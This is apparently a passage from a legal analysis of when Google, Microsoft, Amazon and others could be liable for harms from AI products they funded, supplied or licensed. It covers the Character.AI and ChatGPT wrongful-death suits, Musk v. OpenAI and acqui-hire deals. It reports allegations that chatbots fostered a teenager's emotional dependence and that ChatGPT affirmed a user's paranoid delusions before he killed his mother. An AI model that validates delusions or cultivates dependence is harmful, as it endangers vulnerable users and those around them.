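Either rule applies only if the defendant supplied a part. Conway held that Google had not supplied one if Character Technologies had simply used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. She relied on an earlier case, which held that brand-name drug companies had not supplied a part to a generic manufacturer merely because it chose to copy their label. This limit is important for AI because nearly every model builds on methods that somebody else has published. Without it, a laboratory that published a method might be liable for the products of companies it had never heard of.

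But Garcia had alleged more than copying. She said that Character.AI was "designed and developed on Google's architecture" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. Conway found these allegations sufficient, though they are rather thin. Her order does not mention any specific code, model file or licence passing from Google to the start-up in 2021, and Google maintained that none of its proprietary parts had gone into the app. Document requests might have quickly settled whether any had.

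Conway then had to find that Google had taken part in the integration, and she turned to the cloud contract. According to the complaint, Character.AI needed access to Google's infrastructure to be built and maintained, and it "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" supported Garcia's theory. She contrasted it with a 2006 case in which a seat maker had designed car seats together with Saturn. The court held that this was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car, because most parts are designed to work inside a finished product.

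This is the least convincing step in the order, because renting out the machines a model runs on is different from helping to build the model into an app. The seat maker's work with Saturn on the design seems closer to integration than anything Conway describes Google's cloud staff doing. Every model runs on somebody's chips, so if being necessary counted as participating, every compute provider would participate in the design of all its customers' products. The cloud access makes more sense as one more sign of closeness between two companies that, according to Garcia, already shared their founders and technology.

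Finally, the integration had to cause the defect. Garcia pointed to the model's humanlike manner, which had led Sewell to read too much into its words. Google's own employees had warned of something similar in 2021, which gave the claim much of its force. Other alleged defects had nothing to do with Google's technology. If the app was dangerous mainly because it let children in without checking their ages, a jury could have held Character Technologies liable for its decision and cleared Google.

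Goldman worries that the component ruling could make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for whatever they make with it. He predicts that model makers would respond by offering only their own products, leaving even fewer companies in the market. His worry concerns developers who license their models, but *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), a note for the law firm Winston & Strawn, presents the ruling as resting on Google's technology and infrastructure together.

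### What Google knew

Federal courts in Florida hold a defendant liable for aiding and abetting only if it actually knew of the wrong, not if it merely should have known or was reckless in not finding out.

Many of the precedents concern banks whose customers were running frauds. A bank that overlooks strange transactions, or even disregards obvious red flags, does not have actual knowledge. But claimants rarely have a confession, and courts let them prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence. In a case against Wells Fargo, the bank's own fraud investigator had examined a Ponzi schemer's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on. An appeals court held that the investigator's findings and an internal report on the accounts made it plausible that the bank knew of the scheme.

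Google argued that no one can be liable for knowingly assisting in strict product liability, because strict liability does not require anyone to know about the defect. Conway rejected this argument in a footnote, reasoning that a claimant can still prove the helper knew of a defect even when there is no need to prove that the manufacturer did.

As evidence of Google's knowledge, Conway pointed to the company's research on LaMDA. Internal reports had allegedly revealed the model's defects, and several employees had studied the dangers to users. Conway thought this went further than ignoring red flags. If the allegations were true, Google could plausibly have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

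The inference holds only if Character.AI was essentially LaMDA. Wells Fargo's investigator had examined the fraudster's own accounts, whereas Google's researchers had examined Google's model, and their findings are weak evidence about Character.AI if its founders started from scratch. The quoted warning about users reading too much into the text also came from a published academic paper about language models in general. If knowing of that general risk counts as knowing of a defect, any cloud company whose staff read the paper knows that all its chatbot customers sell defective products.

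Goldman objects instead that Conway could not yet consider what Google had done about the problem after 2021, or what the start-up had changed after leaving. If Google believed that either company had dealt with the danger, it did not actually know that the product was defective. Evidence of that belief could have reversed the result later, at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence and decides whether a jury needs to hear the case.

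Still, Garcia had evidence that Google, unlike most suppliers, had examined the forerunner of its customer's product and declined to release it on safety grounds. If Google's files had shown its managers discussing the old warnings while they negotiated the 2023 cloud deal, her claim that Google knew of the danger would have been strong. Here too, a cloud company that had never studied chatbots would have been safer legally, because it would have had no such warnings in its files.

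### Chips and cloud services tailored to one customer

Conway treated assistance as substantial if it was a "substantial factor" in causing the wrong. Generic and routine business services do not qualify, and Google compared itself to Twitter in *Taamneh*. Conway rejected the comparison because Twitter had treated all its users alike, whereas Google, she wrote, offered its services only to "highly sophisticated parties" and had tailored them to Character Technologies' specific needs. She also gave weight to the amount of help, how long it lasted and the close relationship between the companies.

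How far Google had tailored its services is a question of fact, and Goldman expected that the facts could look quite different later. Google might have produced a standard contract and a long list of other customers renting the same chips. A company that sells only to sophisticated customers does not necessarily give any of them special treatment. A manufacturer of industrial boilers, for example, may treat all its buyers alike.

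Conway also relied too much on the importance of Google's chips to the start-up, since the Supreme Court had rejected that kind of reasoning in *Taamneh*. According to the order's chronology, Character.AI had been available on the web for months before the May 2023 partnership. That makes it harder to believe that the chatbot could not have existed without the partnership, though it might never have served millions of people.

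### A duty to people Google never dealt with

For her negligence claim, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. She first argued that they had a special relationship with him because Character Technologies controlled the app. Conway found no legal authority for this argument. In Florida, a duty to prevent suicide usually falls on someone who has custody of the person, such as a hospital with a confined patient.

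Florida also has a more generous rule, from a 1992 case against an electricity company, *McCain v. Florida Power*. Anyone whose activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a legal duty if they can control the risk. Conway found that the defendants had known of the dangers, had created the risk by releasing Character.AI to the public, and could have controlled it. They therefore had to reduce the risk or make sure others took sufficient precautions.

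The finding covers "Defendants" without separating them, and it fits Google badly because Google had not released Character.AI and had refused to release LaMDA. Conway also did not explain how Google could have controlled the risk. Google could presumably have ended the cloud contract, which might have taken the app offline, at least until the start-up found another provider. It had no obvious way to add age checks or make the characters less seductive. Conway did not discuss whether the power to switch off a customer amounts to control over the risk that the customer creates, which is perhaps the most important question in the case for compute providers.

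Google also had to face a claim that it had unjustly profited from Sewell. Conway rejected the part based on Google's access to models trained on users' conversations, because Florida law requires a direct benefit. But Garcia had also alleged that Google received the user data itself, including Sewell's, and Conway let that part continue while noting that it might turn out to be untrue. The only claim that failed against every defendant was the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

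### Whether renting out computers would have been enough

Suppose Google had never employed the founders or built LaMDA. Suppose it had rented chips to Character Technologies in 2023, accepted a convertible note as payment, and known no more about the start-up than any cloud company would.

Garcia's component claim would very probably fail. The only parts would be chips and servers, and they worked as intended. Google might have helped install the model on them, but that would not have made the app defective, because the characters would have behaved the same way on Amazon's machines.

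The aiding-and-abetting claim would also fail, for lack of actual knowledge. Conway's reasons for thinking the services were substantial assistance would still apply, because they didn't depend on LaMDA, but a claimant must prove both knowledge and assistance. The negligence claim is harder to predict. Florida's rule is broad enough that a sympathetic judge might let the claim continue against a compute provider that could foresee harm to teenagers. But the claim would be weak, because the provider neither designed the app nor offered it to children.

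So Google's computing mattered in *Garcia* because of what Google had allegedly contributed and learned before it rented out any chips. Tech Justice Law, a lawyers' group that represented Sewell's parents, reads the ruling more broadly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, as a path to claims against technology giants that supply money and infrastructure for their partners' harmful products. That reading is right only for a supplier with actual knowledge of the harm.

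A supplier can also acquire that knowledge from public lawsuits. Garcia's was national news from October 2024 and described in detail how the app had allegedly harmed a child. A cloud company might reasonably wait for a court to rule, since allegations are not proof. But a provider that renewed its contract with Character Technologies after several such lawsuits, without asking what had changed, would find it much harder to claim that it had merely missed some red flags.

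### The order after *Cox*

*Cox* does not affect the component claim or the negligence claim, because neither depends on having helped someone else to do wrong. The aiding-and-abetting claim is more vulnerable, because Conway allowed it on the basis of knowledge and substantial help, while *Cox* requires inducement or a service tailored to the wrong. Google allegedly tailored its service to a customer rather than to any wrongdoing, and nothing in the order suggests that it encouraged anyone to endanger children. If courts applied the *Cox* rule to personal injuries, Google would defeat the aiding-and-abetting claim.

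Courts do not have to follow the Supreme Court here, because Garcia sued under Florida law. Conway took her list of factors from *Halberstam*, which a Florida appeals court had cited with approval in 1986, and a judge hearing a similar case today could use the same test. Unlike Mexico in its suit against the gun makers, Garcia also had a single identified customer and a particular injury. Her claim would probably still survive a motion to dismiss before many judges, but Google's lawyers could quote a Supreme Court majority and would be more confident on appeal.

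### The settlements, the later suits and the bankruptcy

*Garcia* itself will not resolve this question. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI had agreed "in principle" to settle several families' lawsuits. The terms were undisclosed, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) counts five cases, in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. A dispute over lawyers' fees followed, and in late February Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as pending.

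The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much Google paid, if anything. A large payment would suggest that its lawyers took the supplier claims seriously, and a token one that Google mainly wanted to avoid having its internal reports on LaMDA presented in court.

Families have kept suing Google over the chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported that three complaints against Google and Character Technologies were filed in federal courts over two days in September 2025. One accused the programmers of marketing a harmful product to children and then walking away "a billion dollars richer". On 13 August 2026 the law firm Gibbs Mura announced another suit, in federal court in northern California, against Google, Character Technologies and both founders. Like Garcia's, it concerns emotional dependence on humanlike characters.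 Conway's order does not bind the judge there, and Google can rely on *Cox* from the start.

Two months later, on 12 October, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not normally those against other defendants, so the families can in principle continue their lawsuits against Google.

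They may have little choice, because the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). That would generally prevent people harmed by the old company from pursuing the buyer. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 40 states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules of the sale, and that the judge intended to overrule them. A child identified only as A.D. also filed a statement through a guardian.

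The auction ended in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.AI owns. The court will consider the sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If both go through, they will raise about $52 million for all the creditors, which is less than 2% of the value of Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI.

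## Microsoft and OpenAI: an investor sued over a company it funds

Google gave up its convertible note, which could have made it a Character.AI shareholder, before Megan Garcia sued. Microsoft still owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It also rents computers to OpenAI, sells products built on its models and has helped review those models before release. Microsoft faces copyright claims, as well as lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to ChatGPT. The death and injury lawsuits are still at an early stage. One of OpenAI's early donors also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI abandon its charitable purpose, and that trial ended in May 2026 without a decision on Microsoft's role.

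### What Microsoft put in and what it got

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk was one of its largest early donors. Microsoft gave it discounted computing in 2016 in exchange for being named as a sponsor. Microsoft's large investments began in 2019, after OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. A federal judge described the early deals in a January 2026 order (FindLaw, *Musk v. Altman*, 2026). Microsoft announced the later terms in October 2025 and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2025, 2026).

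| Date | Investment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Profits of up to $20 billion; Microsoft builds a supercomputer and becomes the only cloud supplier; one-year exclusive licence to sell one model |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | Returns of up to $12 billion; more supercomputing; wider rights to sell OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Returns of up to $60 billion, with the limit rising 20% a year from 2025; wider rights again |
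| Late 2024 | $750 million | A further investment in the for-profit subsidiary |
| October 2025 | None announced | A stake of about 27%, valued at about $135 billion; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of cloud services; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal to supply computing |
| April 2026 | None announced | OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud; Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive; OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap |

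Microsoft did not list a board seat, voting right or veto over releases in either announcement, though it had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from late 2023 until July 2024. The nonprofit kept control of the business after the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

Few of these rights would let Microsoft make ChatGPT safer. A share of the revenue gives Microsoft a reason to want ChatGPT to sell, but no way to fix it. The licence lets Microsoft build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as Copilot. Microsoft can add filters to those products or decline to use a model in them, but it can't do either in ChatGPT.

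One of the 2025 terms was mostly commercial, though it sounds like a safety measure. If OpenAI declared that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can), a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Its confirmation would have ended the revenue share and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights, but would not have determined whether the model was safe to release.

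Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a statement for the British government, describes a Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft runs with OpenAI. The companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. By the time of the statement, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Unlike ordinary investors, Microsoft could have its staff examine a model and raise objections before the public could use it, though objections have much more effect if OpenAI has to wait for the board's approval.

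### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. For months he had been telling ChatGPT that people were spying on him and trying to kill him, and the chatbot had allegedly encouraged these beliefs. When his mother's printer blinked as he walked past, ChatGPT told him it was a surveillance device. Adams had never used ChatGPT.

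First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued in a San Francisco state court on 11 December 2025. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that it was the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft, and the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg had been using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The bank alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch a day before Google, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overrode the safety team's objections.

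The bank alleges much less about Microsoft. It says Microsoft reviewed GPT-4o and signed off on it before release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, 2025). It also alleges that Microsoft "directly benefited" from sales of a model that "it endorsed and helped bring to market" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

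The benefit adds little, because every shareholder benefits when a company sells more. The sign-off is more serious because it would be Microsoft's own conduct, so limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, would be no defence. There is some evidence that Microsoft was involved. In its system card for GPT-4o, a document about the model's testing and risks, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment".

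Microsoft could reply that it checked the model for its own use and did not approve it for anyone else. The thanks to the Bing team, which builds Microsoft's search engine, would fit that explanation.

The bank's account of Altman also makes causation harder to prove. If he was willing to override OpenAI's safety team to beat Google by a day, he might well have ignored Microsoft too. The bank therefore needs evidence that OpenAI could not have released GPT-4o without Microsoft's approval, or at least would have listened if Microsoft had objected. The Deployment Safety Board's rules and minutes would probably be the first documents to ask for.

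An older tort rule might help the bank. A company that takes on a safety task for another company, and should realise that the task protects strangers, can be liable to those strangers if it does the task carelessly. The claimant usually has to show that the carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the work. For example, if OpenAI shortened its own tests because it expected Microsoft to catch any problems, a careless review by Microsoft could have been more dangerous than no review.

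The defendants also include 20 unidentified employees and investors of OpenAI. California lets claimants sue defendants whose names they don't yet know and add the names later. Limited liability would still protect an investor added this way unless it had done something wrong itself.

### The other ChatGPT cases

Soelberg's estate filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in federal court on 29 December 2025. *AI Reporter* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Benesch, contrasts it with the Adams suit "that also names Microsoft". OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state case covered much the same ground. He refused on 13 April 2026, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He ruled on which court should hear the claims and did not decide their merits.

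One of Seeborg's reasons could still matter to Microsoft. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the defendant knew or should have known about. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the risk of violence towards oneself may differ from the risk to someone else. A reviewer at Microsoft might have seen warnings that GPT-4o could worsen a suicidal user's state of mind, but none that it could turn a user against his mother.

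The Adams case is now one of a group of coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that there were about two dozen lawsuits and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Courts normally approve such a team long before they examine the evidence against any particular defendant.

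Some families have apparently decided not to pursue Microsoft. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over the death of Carrier's daughter, describes Microsoft as powering OpenAI's operations but does not seem to name it as a defendant. Adding a defendant with a large legal department can slow a case and make it more expensive, and OpenAI may be able to pay on its own.

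### Musk's claim that Microsoft helped to break a promise

Musk's case against Microsoft went to trial, although nobody had been injured. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. He sued in August 2024, arguing that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He said OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use donated property for its intended charitable purpose, by moving its staff and technology into a business. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

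On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the defendants' motions for summary judgment, so she considered evidence, not just allegations. She rejected Musk's claims that Microsoft had interfered with a contract and had unjustly enriched itself. But she sent the aiding-and-abetting claim to trial because there was "considerable evidence" that Microsoft "had actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing".

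The order includes considerable material on what Microsoft knew. An internal presentation from 2016 described OpenAI as a nonprofit working for humanity, with no need to make a profit and with Musk as co-chair. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether the big donors knew of the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

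Scott was guessing about the donors, which does not show that he knew OpenAI had promised them anything. The evidence from 2020 is harder for Microsoft to explain. That September, Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from an executives' meeting the following month record a wish not "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". Microsoft invested another $2 billion five months later.

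Evidence of assistance was easy to find, because the money, supercomputers and licences were all part of the commercial business that Musk objected to. The 2019 licence even barred OpenAI from making the model open source for a year.

Microsoft had evidence on its side too. OpenAI had stated in the investment agreements that the deals would not breach its obligations to anyone else, and its application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with Musk. Microsoft's trial lawyer, Russell Cohen, told The American Lawyer (2026) that his whole theory was that Microsoft was "a responsible partner with no knowledge of any ..." on the donations. Any investor can ask for a contractual promise like OpenAI's. Such a promise is useful evidence of the investor's good faith, but much less useful if the investor's own emails show that it doubted the promise.

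On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) explains that the jury therefore did not reach the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal. Dechert (2026), Cohen's law firm, described the result as a trial victory for Microsoft. That is accurate, but the jury did not find that Microsoft had behaved properly.

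The January ruling doesn't make it much easier to sue an investor over a death. Musk complained that OpenAI had become a commercial company, and Microsoft's investment directly helped it to do that. In an injury case, the investor's money has also paid for the developer's offices and safety research, not only the harmful product, so the claimant would need evidence that the investor knew of the particular danger and helped with the particular wrong. Gonzalez Rogers kept arguments about AI safety out of the trial as far as she could, saying that there might one day be a federal trial over AI damaging humanity but that this case was not about that.

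Still, the case shows that an investor's files may include its executives' discussions of a company's risks before they put billions into it.

### Whether Microsoft held back OpenAI's computing

Eleven ChatGPT subscribers made a different complaint about Microsoft's power in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a proposed class action under competition law filed in October 2025. They allege that OpenAI had to get all its computing from Microsoft, which also competed with it through Copilot, and that Microsoft deliberately limited the supply. They say this made ChatGPT slower and worse than it should have been and forced OpenAI to delay new features.

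In June 2025 Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy computing from Google. The subscribers say that OpenAI immediately cut its prices for software developers by 80%, and that it also launched more powerful models and long-delayed image features. They call this a "powerful natural experiment".

OpenAI's sudden price cut just after a new supply deal suggests that the deal helped cause it, but the timing doesn't rule out other causes. The same complaint describes a price war that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had started a few months earlier, which would have pushed OpenAI's prices down anyway. OpenAI may also have found cheaper ways to run its models.

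If the subscribers are right about the delays, though, Microsoft slowed the release of new AI models by limiting the supply of chips. That would be real leverage, even if Microsoft allegedly used it to protect its own products and not the public. But it is crude, because having fewer chips would delay a safe model as much as a dangerous one and might tempt a developer to use less computing power for safety tests.

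Microsoft argued at a hearing in April 2026 that the subscribers' alleged injury was indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). In September the judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The ruling did not establish whether Microsoft had restricted the supply. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, so Microsoft would find it much harder to slow the company down.

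### Overseeing a company and running its operations

The 1998 Supreme Court case *United States v. Bestfoods* is useful for distinguishing these kinds of involvement. CPC International owned Ott, a company with a polluted chemical plant. The government wanted CPC to help pay for the clean-up under the federal Superfund law, which makes the "operator" of a polluted site liable.

The Court held that CPC could be liable for its own actions if it had helped to run the plant, but not merely because it owned Ott and supervised it as a parent company normally would. Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?* quotes the test, which is that an operator must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution". Controlling Ott in general was not enough, nor was running a part of the plant that had nothing to do with waste.

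It can be hard to tell which company a person is working for, because the same people often serve as directors of both the parent and the subsidiary. The clearest case is an employee of the parent who has no position at the subsidiary but directs its work, somebody with "no hat to wear but the parent's hat", in a phrase that Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* quotes. Even then, the parent is liable only if this direction goes beyond the accepted norms of parental oversight.

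CPC's environmental affairs director was such a person, and the Supreme Court sent the case back so that CPC's part in running the plant could be examined more closely. Cannon and Michaels (2003) report in *US v. Bestfoods Postscript* that the director asked Ott to keep him informed about pollution problems and to copy him on correspondence. Most parent companies would consider those requests routine. He also gave Ott advice, and at least once recommended delay. Such advice is closer to running the plant, particularly if nobody at the subsidiary feels free to ignore it.

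*Bestfoods* interprets the Superfund law, so its test does not bind a court hearing a claim over a chatbot. CPC also owned all of Ott, whereas Microsoft is a minority shareholder. But under most of tort law a shareholder is liable for its own conduct, and a judge in the Adams case could reasonably borrow the distinction.

Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, its revenue from OpenAI and its former board observer would all count as oversight. Its part in restoring Altman after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 probably would too, since large investors normally influence the choice of chief executive. Rationing OpenAI's computing is less normal, but it affects how much of the product OpenAI can supply, and the Adams estate's complaint is about how the product behaves.

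Running the servers is a harder case, because a computer in one of Microsoft's data centres may well have produced GPT-4o's replies to Soelberg, and Microsoft would then have been literally operating the machine. But the *Bestfoods* test concerns the operations that caused the harm. Here those were the design, testing and release of the chatbot, and a data centre engineer has no say in any of them.

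Microsoft comes closest to liability through its role on the Deployment Safety Board. Its representatives there are Microsoft employees who presumably have no job at OpenAI, and they review what the Adams estate says was defective. If OpenAI needed their approval, they were helping to decide whether to release a dangerous product, but if they could only comment, they were more like the CPC director asking for copies of letters.

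Under the comparison with accepted norms, Microsoft's risk of liability also depends on what other investors do. Joint safety boards are unusual today, so a claimant can argue that Microsoft went well beyond what investors normally do. If every large AI investor had one, taking part would look like ordinary oversight and carry less risk of liability.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

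Amazon and Google appear less exposed to liability. FTC staff wrote in January 2025 that both reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they could not elect its directors. This affects their liability less than one might expect, because electing directors is a form of oversight, which *Bestfoods* protects. A shareholder could be liable if its staff took over the developer's safety testing, even if it had no votes, while a majority shareholder that left the testing alone could avoid liability.

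The other rights the FTC staff described, such as advance notice of important decisions or consultation on them, also look like oversight. At least one of the partnerships let employees work inside the other company's teams, which is riskier. An Amazon engineer who spent a year at Anthropic tuning chips would be unlikely to create a problem, but one who told Anthropic's staff which safety tests to skip could. Neither Amazon nor Google is publicly known to share a release board with Anthropic.

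They do, however, choose which of Anthropic's models to offer on their own cloud services. They make that choice as sellers and don't need a vote at Anthropic to do so. Someone injured by a product that runs on Amazon's Bedrock would do better to start with Amazon's sale of the service than with its stake in Anthropic.

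## Deals that license the technology and hire the staff

A large company can take over most of a start-up's work without buying it. In a licence-and-hire deal, often called an acqui-hire, the large company pays to use the start-up's technology and hires the people who built it. The start-up keeps its name, its remaining products and its debts, and may pass most of the money to its investors. Someone injured by one of those products may have a claim against a company with little money, while the start-up's former staff work for a company that never sold the product.

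These deals used to be small. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that Silicon Valley companies have made them since at least the 2000s, often to hire only a handful of engineers. According to the law firm Torys' article *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), they began as a way to salvage failed start-ups, and global technology companies now make such deals worth billions.

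### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in March 2022. They designed its chatbot, Pi, as a companion that users could treat as a coach or confidante. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues, and almost the whole team eventually moved there.

Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the terms, with the prices removed. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff and paid for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology, so Inflection could still license it to others. In return for another payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claim over the poaching of its employees.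 Microsoft, already an investor in Inflection, increased the line of credit it had given the company. It also agreed to lend some of its new hires back to Inflection for technical support during a transition period.

The American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, reports in *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* that Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue, and that 70 employees left with the founders. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

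Inflection kept Pi and its users, and still owned its models. A new chief executive took over, and the company turned to selling AI to other businesses. Five months after the deal, it announced that it would limit free use of Pi, to reduce the strain on its processors.

### Why the regulator called it a merger

Under UK law, a merger can happen without anyone buying a company. Two "enterprises" must come under common control, and an enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise. It said that each employee had decided individually to resign, that no minimum number had to accept, and that the licence only protected them from being sued for using what they already knew. It also said that Inflection still controlled its own products.

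The CMA disagreed. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a chatbot company's most important asset is the team that keeps improving it. Microsoft had obtained a group with established projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring strangers one at a time. The CMA thought the team and its know-how counted as an enterprise even without the licence. It also found that Microsoft's job offers had depended on Inflection first signing the waiver, which makes it hard to see the moves as unconnected career decisions.

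The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to investigate. Inflection's UK revenue was too small, but the CMA could use market share instead. It counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. Microsoft's and OpenAI's products together had 60–70% of UK visits to chatbot websites, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added no more than 5%.

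The CMA found that it had the power to block the deal, but cleared it in September 2024. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, which competitors could copy if customers wanted it. The CMA therefore saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

Neither finding would help an injured user of Pi get compensation, because a merger regulator looks at whether customers will have worse choices and does not check whether the start-up has kept enough money to pay its debts.

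### Five deals compared

Other large companies have made similar deals, though with considerable differences.

| Deal | What the large company got | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | Non-exclusive licence and a promise not to sue | Two founders and about 70 staff | Pi and a new business selling to companies |
| Amazon and Adept, 2024 | Licence | The founders and about 66% of staff | About a third of the staff |
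| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | Non-exclusive licence | Two co-founders and some research staff | The coding product and most of the staff, which another start-up soon bought |
| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | A large minority stake | The chief executive and some staff | The data-labelling business, under a new chief executive |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | Non-exclusive licence for chip technology | The founder and several other executives | A cloud computing service |

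Unlike the companies in the other deals, Meta bought shares, so it is a strategic investor in Scale as well as the new employer of Scale's former chief executive.

The price of these deals can be hard to establish. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the Groq deal at $17 billion, while ServerNews' *Минюст США проверит сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (2026) puts it at $20 billion. Groq had earlier been valued at $7 billion, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*. On either figure, Nvidia paid more than twice the whole company's earlier valuation for a licence that Groq may also sell to others, so it was presumably paying for the staff too.

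In August 2026 the same Chinese news site reported that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license models from the start-up Poolside, invest another $1 billion in it and hire more than 100 of its staff.

### The American regulators' response

In the United States, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing most mergers worth more than $133.9 million. Companies that make licence-and-hire deals generally hold that this duty does not apply to them. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that a licence followed by a round of hiring looks on paper like two normal business decisions.

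Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged both agencies not to let large technology companies escape merger review in this way. In January FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that the agency could examine such a deal even if nobody had filed a notification (Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws*, 2026). In March the FTC's top antitrust official said that the deals appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

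The FTC and DOJ are considering whether those notification rules should cover licence-and-hire deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable" (*Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*, 2026). A new rule would be hard to write. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that it could also cover large numbers of ordinary licences that nobody has to report today. In June Ferguson told MLex that the FTC was getting better at finding these deals before they closed, and that companies no longer needed them because his agency would not delay a lawful merger.

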